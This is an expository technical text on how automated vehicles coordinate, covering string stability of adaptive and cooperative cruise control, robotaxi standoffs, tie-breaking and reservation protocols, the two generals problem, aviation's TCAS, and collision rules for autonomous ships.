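*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports that all seven car models tested, which were on sale in 2018, were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. The tests covered more than 1,200 miles and included models from two manufacturers. A lead car changed speed in set patterns, and the test car followed with its adaptive cruise control on. Because the manufacturers keep their software secret, the researchers modelled each car by fitting the controller above, with a measurement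 delay and a minimum gap at standstill, to the car's behaviour.

The cars were far from the stability limit. The fitted values of k₁ lie between 0.012 and 0.071, those of k₂ are below 0.34, and the headways run from about 0.5 to 2.1 seconds. With these values, the left side of the condition without delay is between 0.3 and 0.9, while stability requires 2. The fitted delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds raise the requirement further. A longer gap alone could therefore not have made these cars stable at any setting available to their drivers.

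To check the result on the road, Gunter and colleagues had seven identical cars follow a lead car at 50 mph (80 km/h) with the shortest gap setting. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each follower slowed more than the car ahead of it. The last car slowed by 25 mph, and its ACC, which could not operate below 25 mph, handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed grew by about 23% per car on average. The real line was less stable than the fitted model, which had predicted that the last car would stay above 30 mph.

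A driver in the seventh car would therefore have had to take over during a strong slowdown that began as a mild one seven cars ahead. No test of that car behind a single leader would have shown this.

A string-unstable line of vehicles can still damp some disturbances. In the worked example, waves shorter than 16 seconds shrink even at the unstable headway. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the unstable ACC of a 2015 electric car could also damp some disturbances in a line of moderate length. Neither study measured human drivers under the same conditions, and the researchers who tested the seven models caution that commercial ACC might still amplify waves less than people do.

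### What the leader's acceleration adds

Radar and lidar detect that the car ahead has slowed down only after its speed has begun to change. A V2V message can report its acceleration directly. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) uses such messages, and in the simple controller this adds one term, k₃ × (acceleration of the car ahead). The same derivation then gives, for k₃ between 0 and 1,

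k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2(1 − k₃).

With k₃ = 0.5, the right-hand side falls from 2 to 1, and the smallest stable headway falls from 1.53 to about 0.85 seconds. A lane could then carry about 3,530 cars an hour instead of 2,120.

The formula also shows why the tightest platoons are difficult. Some designs for trucks hold a fixed distance at all speeds, so h is zero. The left side is then also zero, and only k₃ = 1 meets the condition. Each truck would have to copy the acceleration of the truck ahead exactly and without delay, and even then disturbances would pass down the line at the same size. Designers of such platoons therefore often have the first truck broadcast its motion to all the others, which makes the whole line depend on one transmitter.

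*Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data* (Milanés and Shladover, 2014) compared autonomous and cooperative adaptive cruise control (ACC) on four identical Infiniti cars. The factory ACC used lidar and kept a headway of 1.1 seconds. The cooperative version received the current and target speeds of the car ahead by radio and kept a headway of 0.6 seconds. The lead car varied its speed between 25.5 and 29.5 metres per second, gently at first and then with accelerations of up to about 1 metre per second squared.

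With two cars, the factory ACC responded late and overshot the leader's speed, and the overshoot grew with the acceleration. The cooperative car responded almost at once, with hardly any error in its headway. When the leader braked hardest, the ACC car braked harder than the leader, while the cooperative car braked more gently than the leader. With four cars in a row, the ACC line amplified the speed changes, while the cooperative line stayed smooth even though its headway was little more than half as long. Similarly, Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues found in the Netherlands in 2011, using six Toyota Priuses, that their cooperative controller kept the line stable over a wider range of settings than factory ACC.

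The test conditions were favourable. The cars in each test were identical, and the Infinitis' speed changes were mild enough to avoid gear changes and the software's limits on acceleration and braking. The line of four cars was also short. A disturbance that grew by 2% per car would be only 6% larger at the end of such a line, but 80% larger after thirty followers.

### When the messages stop

Suppose ten connected cars follow a leader at 25 metres per second, each with a headway of 1 second. While messages arrive, the left side of the condition is 1.2 and the requirement is 1, so the line is stable. If the messages stop and the gaps stay the same, k₃ falls to zero and the requirement rises to 2, so the line becomes unstable even though every car's sensors, brakes and software work as before.

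The worst wave takes 24 seconds to complete one cycle, so losing messages for half a second hardly affects its growth. The same loss is more dangerous during sudden hard braking. If two cars have equally good brakes, the follower avoids a collision only if its headway is at least as long as its delay in responding. A car with a headway of 0.6 seconds must therefore begin to brake within 0.6 seconds of the car ahead, whether or not it receives a message. If messages are lost for half a second just as the car ahead brakes, the loss can use up nearly all of that time.

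For longer losses, the cars can fall back on opening their gaps to 1.53 seconds. Each car then needs 13 metres more, so the tenth follower has to drop back 133 metres from the leader. If it drives 2 metres per second slower than the leader, this takes more than a minute. The fallback therefore creates a disturbance of its own, which forces the traffic behind to slow down as well. If the cars open their gaps faster, they finish sooner but send a stronger wave backwards.

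Radio congestion adds to the problem because it delays messages in dense traffic, when short gaps make growing waves most likely. A controller could guard against this by lengthening its headway as soon as messages become less frequent. The longer headway would reduce road capacity somewhat in heavy traffic, when road operators most want it.

### Lines of mixed cars

For many years, most lines will contain human drivers, cars with ordinary ACC and connected cars from several makers. As long as each car responds only to the one directly ahead, the effect of the whole line on a small wave is the product of the individual ratios R. So if every car meets the string stability condition by itself, any mixture of them meets it too, and manufacturers would not need to agree on settings or test every combination. The order of the cars does not affect the size of the wave at the end of the line, though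 it may affect how rough the ride is for the cars in the middle.

A connected car meets the condition only while it follows another connected car. With the settings above and a headway of 1 second for every car, a car that receives messages exceeds its requirement of 1 by 0.2, and a car without messages falls short by 0.8. For very slow waves, which are the demanding case, these surpluses and shortfalls add up along the line. One unconnected car creates two shortfalls, its own and that of the car behind it, which receives no messages. Offsetting both takes the surpluses of eight cars that do receive messages. Slow waves therefore grow again in this line if more than about one car in ten is unconnected.

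This calculation suggests little benefit in the early years of deployment, when connected cars will seldom follow each other. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (Mu, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) proposes two remedies. A connected car behind an unconnected one can use messages from a connected car further ahead, or it can change lanes to get behind a connected car. In the paper's traffic simulations, the first remedy improved comfort and efficiency even when only 10% of cars were connected. At best, platoon formation rose by 24%, acceleration fell by 11% and fuel use fell by 7%.

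The first idea helps with the simple controller. If the car behind the unconnected one receives the acceleration of the car two places ahead, that message counters very slow waves as well as one from the car directly in front would. The unconnected car then creates only one shortfall, and the line can tolerate one such car in five.

A car that receives a message has to know where in the traffic the sender is. Mu and colleagues note that satellite positioning in ordinary cars can be wrong by 1 to 4 metres. A motorway lane is only about 3.5 metres wide, so a car could easily mistake a message from the next lane for one from its own, and then brake and accelerate with the traffic in that lane. To prevent this, their software compares the position and speed in each message with what the car's radar measures, and accepts the sender only after several consecutive matches. They assume that identification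 takes twice as long when another car blocks the radar's clear view of the sender.

Messages from different makers can also differ in meaning. One car might transmit the acceleration its sensors measure, and another the acceleration its controller has just requested, which comes a fraction of a second earlier. A follower tuned for one will respond too early or too late to the other. Tests can reveal such mismatches only if they mix vehicles from different makers, as tests with multi-brand truck platoons do.

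A connected car can also help the traffic behind it. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) describes an automated car that receives messages from a connected human-driven car following it and adjusts its speed to calm that traffic. A disturbance in a line ordinarily travels only backwards, but here information also travels forwards, so the cars respond to each other in a loop, like cars on a ring road. The multiplication rule no longer holds for such a loop, and a car that is harmless in any ordinary line could be part of an unstable loop, so engineers have to analyse the loop's stability as a whole.

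The largest attempt to calm real traffic in this way was in November 2022, when the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used a roadside system that tracks every vehicle on that stretch to analyse the effect of a single controlled car in one of the four lanes. The speeds around it varied less over time and from vehicle to vehicle. This is better evidence than a ring road gives, because the other drivers could change lanes and had no instructions. However, rush-hour traffic differs from minute to minute, so it is harder to know what would have happened without the car, and the effect of one car does not show how much all 100 achieved.

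### Human variability and identical machines

Milanés and Shladover concluded that ordinary ACC could cause bigger jams than human drivers do. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that people damp disturbances because their responses vary, whereas small errors build up into waves when machines all respond the same way.

The researchers' main comparison uses recordings of 25 human-driven cars in single file on a straight road in Hefei, China. They kept the first car's recorded movements and replaced the other 24 with simulated cars that used the model and fitted values from Gunter and colleagues. In the calmest of four scenarios, both lines averaged about 28 km/h, but the standard deviation of speed was 5.9 km/h for the human drivers and 31.4 km/h for the simulated cars, which spent 36% of the time almost at a standstill.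 Across the four scenarios, the simulated cars used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel as the human-driven cars.

The size of this difference is not credible. The simulation was supposed to limit acceleration and braking commands to 3 metres per second squared, yet the root-mean-square acceleration in the calmest scenario was 6.2. The researchers attribute the excess to hard braking in stop-and-go traffic. But if no car sped up faster than 3 metres per second squared, some must have braked harder than 12 to produce that figure, which ordinary tyres cannot do. Gunter and colleagues also tested their cars only above 40 km/h, and some of the car models switch ACC off below that speed. Three of the four scenarios averaged under 30 km/h, where nobody had checked the fitted model.

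The human drivers were not always stable either. The researchers chose scenarios ranging from smooth driving to strongly growing waves, and in one the human drivers were almost stationary 15% of the time. Drivers on the ring roads produced waves in every run that Stern and colleagues report. Human driving seems to damp disturbances in some conditions and amplify them in others, and short gaps probably explain much of the difference.

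A more basic problem with blaming uniformity is that the simulated cars were not only identical to each other but also had unstable controllers, so they differed from the human drivers in two ways. With the simple controller, a thousand identical cars with a headway of 1.6 seconds would damp every small wave, so uniformity alone does not cause instability. Variety also does little to prevent it. If headways averaged 1 second with a standard deviation of half a second, the variation would raise the average left side of the condition for very slow waves from 1.2 to 1.25, still far below 2.

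An unstable design can be worse when all the cars in a line are identical, because they all amplify waves of the same period most strongly. In a line of different cars, that period varies from car to car, so no single wave is amplified most by all of them. Widespread use of one controller also means that nearby cars share its faults, whereas one poor controller among many good ones has little effect.

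Zhou and colleagues do not recommend random behaviour. Their most interesting evidence is that the largest gaps human drivers leave grow slowly with speed at first, then much faster above a turning point, which lay between 14 and 34 km/h for the 11 drivers in a separate test. In recordings of 22 commercial ACC systems, gaps grow in proportion to speed, with no turning point. The extra space that people leave could absorb a disturbance before the next driver has to brake. If this explanation is right, automated cars could all use the same rule. Simulating the same controller with human-like gaps, and then with gaps that vary at random around the same average, would show whether the rule or the randomness matters. The calculation above covers only fixed differences between cars, so it cannot settle whether drivers gain further stability by changing their gaps from moment to moment.

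## Deciding which vehicle goes first

Cars in a single lane do not have to decide which goes first, because they are already in order. Where a street narrows or two paths cross, one car has to wait, and if each waits for the other, neither moves. Computer scientists call this deadlock. Bystanders have filmed robotaxis in situations much like this on public roads.

### Robotaxi standoffs on video

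A video from late October 2026 shows three robotaxis, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon-owned Zoox, blocking each other on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. The fullest account of it is *誰會讓路？* in World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper. Cars are parked along both sides of the street. The Cybercab and the Waymo are heading the same way, but the Cybercab is stuck behind a parked car and the Waymo has taken the open lane. The Zoox comes towards them, then backs up a little at a time until a parked car behind it blocks it. Meanwhile, the Waymo keeps closing in, although there seems to be enough space to pass the Zoox. The video ends before any of them gets out.

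The video does not show why the Waymo kept closing in. Some commenters guessed that its software mistook the front of the Zoox for the rear and followed it as it would any car ahead. That is plausible because the Zoox looks much the same from both ends, but only Waymo's records could confirm it. Accounts of the video also disagree about which car reversed. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a post on a Chinese news portal, says it was the Cybercab.

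In August 2026, Miami New Times reported on a 21-second video of two Waymos standing motionless at a junction in Miami Beach while traffic builds up behind one of them. The standoff ends when one of the Waymos turns right. The person filming guesses that both cars are trying to turn and "can't figure it out". The newspaper could not establish when this happened, and Waymo did not immediately respond to its questions.

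In April 2026, Vezess, a Hungarian car website, described a video of three driverless Jaguars in a narrow street. Two meet and stop, a third arrives, and they creep forward, stop and try again. Vezess's own explanation is that each car was waiting for the others to react. The website gives no place, date or company statement.

Autonomous cars can also block a street because they have collided. In December 2025, a video of three Waymos blocking a street in San Francisco spread as a "standoff". According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" while turning round in a dead-end street. The third could not get past, and no rule about who goes first would have freed them.

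The videos therefore show that robotaxis sometimes block each other and make other road users wait, but not how often this happens or whether a failure to agree caused any one case. Encounters between fleets are becoming more common. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla went from 42 registered autonomous vehicles in Texas in May to more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months. If two fleets on the same streets both double, meetings between them roughly quadruple, because twice as many cars each meet twice as many cars from the other fleet.

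### Why identical cars can get stuck

Suppose two identical cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, at the same distance and speed. Their software is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same action. Because the situation is symmetrical, both cars receive the same inputs, so both go or both wait. Either way, the situation stays symmetrical, and their next decisions will match too. Better software does not help as long as it is deterministic and both cars run it on matching inputs.

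A near tie can leave two cars in disagreement about which should go first, even though real streets are never perfectly symmetrical. Suppose the first car to arrive goes first, and two cars arrive a tenth of a second apart. If each can misjudge the other's arrival by two tenths of a second, both may calculate that they came second and wait, or both may calculate that they came first and go.

Traffic law breaks some ties by position. At an American four-way stop, a driver who arrives at the same time as another generally gives way to the one on the right. This works for two cars on neighbouring approaches, and for three. With four, every car has another on its right, so all four wait. The rule also gives no answer to two cars that meet head-on in a narrow street, since neither is on the other's right. (Ships have right-of-way rules that assign roles by position in much the same way, and cars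 that learn from each other may develop conventions of their own.)

Random choice can break a tie that a fixed rule cannot. Suppose two cars each go with probability 1/2 in each round, independently of the other. Half the time exactly one goes, which breaks the tie. Both go a quarter of the time, and neither goes in the remaining quarter. If the cars creep forward slowly enough to stop again, they can repeat this until one gets through. This takes two rounds on average, and the chance of still being tied after five is 1 in 32.

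With three cars that want the same space, a probability of 1/2 works less well. Exactly one goes with probability 3/8, nobody goes with probability 1/8, and two or more go half the time. For n cars that each go with probability p, the chance that exactly one goes is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is greatest when p = 1/n. Three cars should therefore each go with probability 1/3. Exactly one then goes 44% of the time, and two or more go 26% of the time. The first car gets away after 2.25 rounds on average, and the remaining two need another two rounds to settle their order. The cars also need to agree on how many of them there are, which is difficult if a parked van hides one from another.

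Designers can reduce false starts by lowering the probability that each car goes in a given round, but standoffs then take longer to resolve. If two cars each go with probability 1/10, they need 5.6 rounds on average, instead of two when the probability is 1/2. However, they both set off together only about once in every 18 standoffs on average, compared with once in every two.

Cars can also wait for a random time before setting off. If two cars each draw a delay between zero and five seconds, and each needs half a second to notice that the other has moved, they will set off too close together 19% of the time. Drawing from zero to ten seconds reduces this to about 10%. The random numbers must differ from car to car, because two copies of the same software that start their random number generators from the same value will draw the same delays and remain tied.

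Companies do not publish their driving policies, so robotaxis may already use something of this kind. A company can correct ties between its own cars. In CBS News' *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida* (2026), a Waymo manager responded to a question about earlier videos of hesitating Waymos by saying that the company can send software improvements to its whole fleet. But Waymo cannot ensure through its own updates that a Zoox will respond to its cars as predicted.

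### What messages add

Messages can break a tie by letting two cars compare the same pair of numbers. In the near tie above, each car could broadcast its arrival time. Both cars would then agree on the order even if one of the times were slightly wrong, and for deciding who goes first, this agreement matters more than accuracy. If the times are equal, the cars can compare random numbers or identity numbers instead.

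Sharing plans can also correct a misunderstanding. If the commenters' guess about Austin is right, a single intent-sharing message from the Zoox would have shown the Waymo that the Zoox was oncoming traffic. Such messages can arrive well before the vehicles meet, while one of them can still wait in a gap between parked cars.

Two cars that exchange messages can still fail to decide which goes first, because both may offer the right of way, or both request it, at the same time. ETSI's cost scale cannot break the tie, because manufacturers calculate their costs in different ways. The cars need a rule that gives one of them priority, and both manufacturers must have implemented the same rule.

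Messages also cannot create room for a vehicle to move. In November 2026 another Cybercab got stuck in Austin, this time between two Waymos. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces photographs that show one Waymo facing the Cybercab and another right behind it. According to the Cybercab's passenger, the Waymo in front had turned into the wrong lane. The Cybercab could not give way because it was blocked at both ends. Either the Waymo in front had to reverse, or the one behind had to reverse first and then the Cybercab. An agreement between only the two facing cars would not be enough if it required the Cybercab to reverse.

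### Reserving space at a junction

A central manager avoids ties by dealing with one request at a time. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, 2008) describes the best-known design for such a manager. A computer at the junction divides the ground into small tiles and records which car has reserved each tile at each moment.

An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its lane, the turn it wants to make, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. The manager then simulates the crossing in small time steps and notes which tiles the car would occupy, with a safety margin around it. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves them all and sends a confirmation, which states when and how the car must enter. No car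 may enter without one. A car that can no longer meet these terms cancels its reservation and sends a new request. After crossing, the car reports that it has finished.

Suppose car A will arrive at 10.0 seconds and occupy the central tile from 10.4 to 11.0. Car B, on the crossing road, requests an arrival at 10.2, which would put it on that tile at 10.6, so the manager rejects the request. B slows down and requests an arrival at 11.0, which puts it on the tile at 11.4, and the manager accepts. Neither car has to stop. If the manager had received both requests at the same instant, it would still have processed one first, which would have broken the tie.

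Lost messages cause delays but not collisions. If a request is lost, the car receives no answer, slows down and sends another. If the confirmation is lost, the manager keeps some tiles empty for a car that never comes. This requires each car to receive its confirmation while it can still stop before the junction. A car at 14 metres per second that reacts within half a second and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 56 metres to stop.

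In simulation, Dresner and Stone found that reservations led to much shorter delays than traffic signals when all the cars were automated. They also designed a version that keeps traffic lights for human drivers, but its advantage depends on most cars being automated. Reservations can also cause deadlocks. If a car at the back of a queue reserves the junction while the car in front has no reservation, the car behind cannot use its slot and the car in front may be unable to get one. The manager can prevent this by refusing requests from cars further back until the car in front has a reservation.

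The design needs a computer at every junction. Nobody will install one at every narrow place between parked cars, so the vehicles there have to decide among themselves which goes first.

### Coordination without a central manager

Under SAE's J3186 protocol, the cars affected by a manoeuvre, rather than a manager, approve it. A car that needs others to make room sends them its manoeuvre as a series of steps, each of which would occupy a stretch of road for a certain time. Each of those cars accepts or refuses. If all of them accept, the requester announces that it has reserved the space and begins. Otherwise it has to drop the plan or propose another.

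The requesting car also has to work out which vehicles need to agree, which a junction manager does not have to do. If the requesting car's sensors miss a motorcycle, or if the motorcycle has no radio, every car it asked may agree to a manoeuvre that is still dangerous. The requesting car therefore still needs to check with its own sensors that the space is free, even after every car has agreed.

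In ETSI's scheme, a car can also consent by changing the trajectory it broadcasts. Because the car repeats its trajectory regularly, a lost message only delays the consent until the next one arrives. However, the requester may mistake an unrelated change for consent. The car may have slowed down for a pedestrian, for example, and could speed up again once the pedestrian has crossed.

Many conflicts need no negotiation if cars act on status messages early enough. *FORESEE* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) presents a lane-change rule that uses only the positions and speeds that connected cars already broadcast. A car takes each lane's speed to be that of the slowest vehicle in that lane within 500 metres ahead, and compares it with the speed the car would choose on an empty road.

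Suppose the slowest vehicle in the right lane is travelling at 22 metres per second, and the middle lane is faster. A car in the middle lane moves right if its desired speed is below 1.3 × 22 − 0.5, or 28.1 metres per second. A car in the right lane moves left if its desired speed is above 1.3 × 22 + 0.5, or 29.1 metres per second. The 1 metre per second gap between the thresholds keeps cars from switching back and forth. In either case, the car changes lanes only if neither it nor the car behind it in the new lane would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared.

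The researchers simulated a 5-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction and compared their rule, FORESEE, with MOBIL, a standard model in which a car considers only its immediate neighbours. At 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, the average speed was 91.7 km/h with FORESEE and 87.2 km/h with MOBIL. Cars also changed lanes less often with FORESEE, and capacity was higher by 532 vehicles an hour. At that density, this must be the total for all six lanes, or about 90 vehicles an hour per lane. In very light and very dense traffic, the two rules gave similar average speeds.

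The difference was much larger when there was an obstacle in the right lane. With MOBIL, cars looked for a gap only when they reached the obstacle or the queue behind it. With FORESEE, they moved over well in advance, and four to six times fewer vehicles got stuck. When only half the vehicles were connected, FORESEE still sorted traffic into faster and slower lanes, though less clearly. The paper does not give speeds or numbers of stuck vehicles for that case.

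These results do not show how much of the benefit comes from radio. FORESEE uses more information than MOBIL, but it also has a different goal. It is designed to sort traffic by speed, while MOBIL is designed to gain acceleration immediately. Testing a version of FORESEE limited to a car's own sensors would separate the two effects.

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues distinguish their rule from a negotiation. The rule reduces the number of conflicts but cannot settle those that remain. If a car in the left lane and a car in the right lane both see the same gap in the middle lane, both can pass the braking check, because it considers the car behind in the new lane but not a car entering from the other side. One of them then has to give way, and the researchers see manoeuvre coordination as a useful addition for such cases.

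### The two generals problem

No protocol can make two vehicles certain that they have agreed over radio, because any message may be lost. The computer scientist Jim Gray popularised this problem in 1978 as the story of two generals. Their armies stand on opposite hills and will win only if both attack at the same time. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy in the valley may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but cannot know whether it arrived. If the first general confirms the confirmation, he has the same doubt about his own message.

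More messages do not help. Suppose some exchange guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, and take the shortest one that works. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so must do the same thing in either case. Since the generals always act together, the receiver must also do the same thing in either case. The generals could therefore leave out the last message, which contradicts the assumption that no shorter exchange works. The only remaining possibility is an exchange with no messages, and generals who have never communicated cannot arrange an attack.

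Repeating a message makes failure less likely, but a burst of losses can swallow every copy, so the risk never reaches zero.

Two cars at a narrow place have an easier problem than the generals, who fail if only one of them acts. Only one car should go at a time, and a protocol can prevent both from going at once by making waiting the default. Suppose car B has priority and car A asks to go first. B stops claiming the space before it sends its consent, and A does not move until it has received that consent. If the consent is lost, both cars wait, which causes a delay but no danger. The protocol must be safe even if the last message is lost, whichever message that is.

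B does not know whether A received its consent, so B limits how long it will wait. Suppose B promises to keep clear until 10 seconds past the minute, and A needs 4 seconds to get through. A may then enter no later than 6 seconds past. If the two clocks may differ by a tenth of a second, B waits until 10.1 seconds past. Before driving on, it checks with its own sensors that the space is empty, in case A has broken down halfway. If the consent is lost, B waits several seconds unnecessarily.

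Withdrawing consent is more dangerous than giving it. If B sends a cancellation and the message is lost, A will set off as though it still had permission, so B must keep clear until A confirms the cancellation or the time limit passes. By contrast, a car in a reservation system can safely cancel its own slot with a single message, because the worst result is that the junction stands empty during that slot.

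Waiting is also a safe default only while the car still has room to stop. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 100 metres before the end of a slip road, must brake at just over 3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it waits another second for an answer, it has 75 metres left and must brake at more than 4 metres per second squared. On a fast road, a car therefore needs a deadline after which it treats silence as a refusal.

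### Aviation's collision avoidance system

Airliners have used a protocol of this kind, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), for decades. It is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It has no central manager and works between aircraft from different makers and airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration describes the procedure in *Introduction to TCAS II, Version 7.1* (2011). Each aircraft queries the transponders of others nearby, calculates their distance from the delay in their replies, and reads their altitude from the replies. If another aircraft is on course to come too close within roughly 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, the computer chooses whether its own aircraft should climb or descend. It then alerts the crew and sends the other aircraft a matching restriction. For example, an aircraft that has chosen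 to climb instructs the other not to pass above it, so the other aircraft's computer has to choose a descent.

Two aircraft at the same altitude can still make the same choice at the same moment, before either has received the other's message. Each aircraft has a 24-bit address, and in this case the one with the higher address reverses its choice. This works because no two aircraft share an address and both computers apply the same rule, even though the address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb.

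TCAS is still subject to the two generals problem, but it reduces the harm from a lost message. The computers on the two aircraft repeat their coordination messages about once a second while the danger lasts. Each aircraft also tracks the other independently, and if one is already higher, the computers will usually choose opposite directions even without the messages.

Cars could break ties by address in the same way, but connected cars regularly change their identifiers to prevent anyone from tracking their owners, so the order could change in the middle of a negotiation. A permanent number would always favour the same cars. This hardly matters for aircraft, which almost never need the tie-break, but a robotaxi whose number ranked last would give way in every tie, perhaps several times a day. Using a new random number for each encounter avoids this, provided that neither car can change its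 number after seeing the other's.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were at the same altitude on crossing courses. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb and the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller repeated his instruction because he did not know about either TCAS instruction.

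The two TCAS computers had coordinated their instructions correctly, but this failed to prevent the accident because the controller, who was not part of that coordination, gave one crew a contradictory instruction. German accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the crew should have followed TCAS, but also that the rules for combining TCAS with air traffic control were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators later clarified that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. TCAS version 7.1 also improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one aircraft does not follow them.

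On the road, many people could be in the controller's position. A police officer may wave one car through, a remote worker may tell a stuck robotaxi to proceed, or a human driver may take the space that two connected cars have arranged between them. Manufacturers need a common ranking of such instructions. An officer's signal should probably come first, as it does for human drivers, and the car that receives it should immediately notify the other car that the agreement is cancelled. A remote worker's instruction should rank below the agreement. If car B has agreed to keep clear for ten seconds and a remote worker tells it to go after three, it should wait the remaining seven, because car A may already be moving.

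## Collision avoidance between autonomous ships

Ships mostly avoid each other by turning early, because a large ship can cover more than a nautical mile (1.85 km) before it stops, and it then drifts with the wind and current. Two cars that meet at a narrow place, by contrast, can stop while they settle which goes first. Two ships that meet head-on at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour) each approach each other at 30 knots. If they were 3 nautical miles apart, they would collide in six minutes if neither turned.

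Six minutes is generous compared with the four seconds of a motorway merge, but a late turn achieves much less than an early one. If one ship turns by an angle θ and the other keeps straight on at the same speed, they pass each other at a distance of

d × sin(θ/2),

where d is the distance between them when the ship turns. At 3 nautical miles, a turn of 30 degrees gives a passing distance of 0.78 nautical miles, and a turn of 10 degrees only 0.26. If the ship waits three minutes, the 30-degree turn gives 0.39. The real figures are smaller, because the formula ignores the time a ship needs to turn.

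Ships are harder to predict than cars because they can turn either way on the open sea, where no lane markings or kerbs limit their path. Most ships that an autonomous ship meets have human crews, whose officers sometimes resolve unclear situations by voice radio.

### Rules for two ships

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) date from 1972. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency reprints them in *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*, a notice published in 2004. For ships in sight of one another, Rules 13 to 15 decide who must act:

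- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** The overtaking ship keeps out of the way. A ship is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the direction at right angles to its keel.
- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two power-driven ships both turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** Of two power-driven ships, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead if it can.

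Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to act early and substantially. Under Rule 17, the other ship, called the stand-on ship, must keep its course and speed. It may act once the give-way ship is clearly not doing enough, and it must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Under Rule 8, a ship should act in ample time and turn far enough for others to notice by eye or on radar. It should avoid a series of small turns and any turn that brings it too close to a third ship.

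Like the address comparison in aviation's TCAS, these roles break a tie without negotiation. However, the rules contain few numbers. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) points out that the rules were written for people, so programmers have to turn phrases such as "ample time" into figures. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which monitors whether an autonomous ship keeps to the rules, counts an approach within 10 degrees either side of the bow as head-on. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) trains software that must give way only after an encounter has lasted a set time. Different manufacturers could choose different figures.

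Different figures do little harm at the boundary between head-on and crossing, because the ship with the other on its starboard bow will usually turn to starboard in either case. They are more dangerous at the boundary between crossing and overtaking. Suppose ship A approaches ship B from behind, on B's starboard side. B's program places A 24 degrees behind B's beam, so it classifies A as overtaking and B stands on. A's program has to estimate B's heading and calculates 21 degrees, so it classifies A as crossing and A also stands on, which means neither ship turns.

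Under Rule 13, a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking another must assume that it is. Unlike an officer, a program needs an explicit test for doubt. For example, it could treat every angle within 5 degrees of the line between crossing and overtaking as overtaking.

### A conflict between three ships

All these duties apply to pairs of vessels. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) emphasises that the COLREGs do not explicitly cover encounters of more than two.

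Suppose three ships, one northbound, one westbound and one eastbound, are each 3 nautical miles from the same point. All are travelling at 15 knots, so they will reach it together in 12 minutes. The northbound ship must give way to the westbound ship, which is on its starboard side. The eastbound ship is on its port side and must give way to it, which requires the northbound ship to keep its course and speed, so the northbound ship cannot meet both duties. The westbound ship must keep its course and speed for the northbound ship, but turn to starboard for the eastbound ship, which it is meeting head-on. Only the eastbound ship can meet both its duties, by turning to starboard.

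Suppose the northbound ship slows to 9 knots, which lets the westbound ship pass ahead with about a nautical mile to spare. At the same moment, the eastbound ship turns 20 degrees to starboard, which would take it about 0.7 nautical miles clear of the northbound ship if that ship kept its speed. Each manoeuvre alone would keep two of the ships apart, but together they bring the northbound and eastbound ships to the same place in just under 13 minutes. If the northbound ship had turned 30 degrees to starboard instead of slowing, it would have passed more than a nautical mile from both other ships.

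Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, and an experienced officer would probably choose the turn. The 2026 paper on posetal games gives software a way to make such choices. In a posetal game, each player has a partly ordered list of priorities. In the paper, avoiding a collision ranks above strict compliance with the encounter rules. The paper claims to be the first to extend the COLREGs systematically to any number of vessels. Its case study assumes good visibility. The northbound ship's program can use such a ranking to decide which duty to break. The other two ships can predict that decision only if their programs use the same ranking or the northbound ship sends them its plan.

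### Turning, predicting again and turning back

The programs in this example would recalculate long before the 13 minutes were up, but recalculating can repeat the mistake. Many collision-avoidance programs assume that other ships will keep their present course and speed. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), for instance, makes this assumption in its simulations and concentrates on cases where the controlled ship gives way. The assumption is reasonable if the other ship is standing on, but fails if that ship's program is also calculating a turn.

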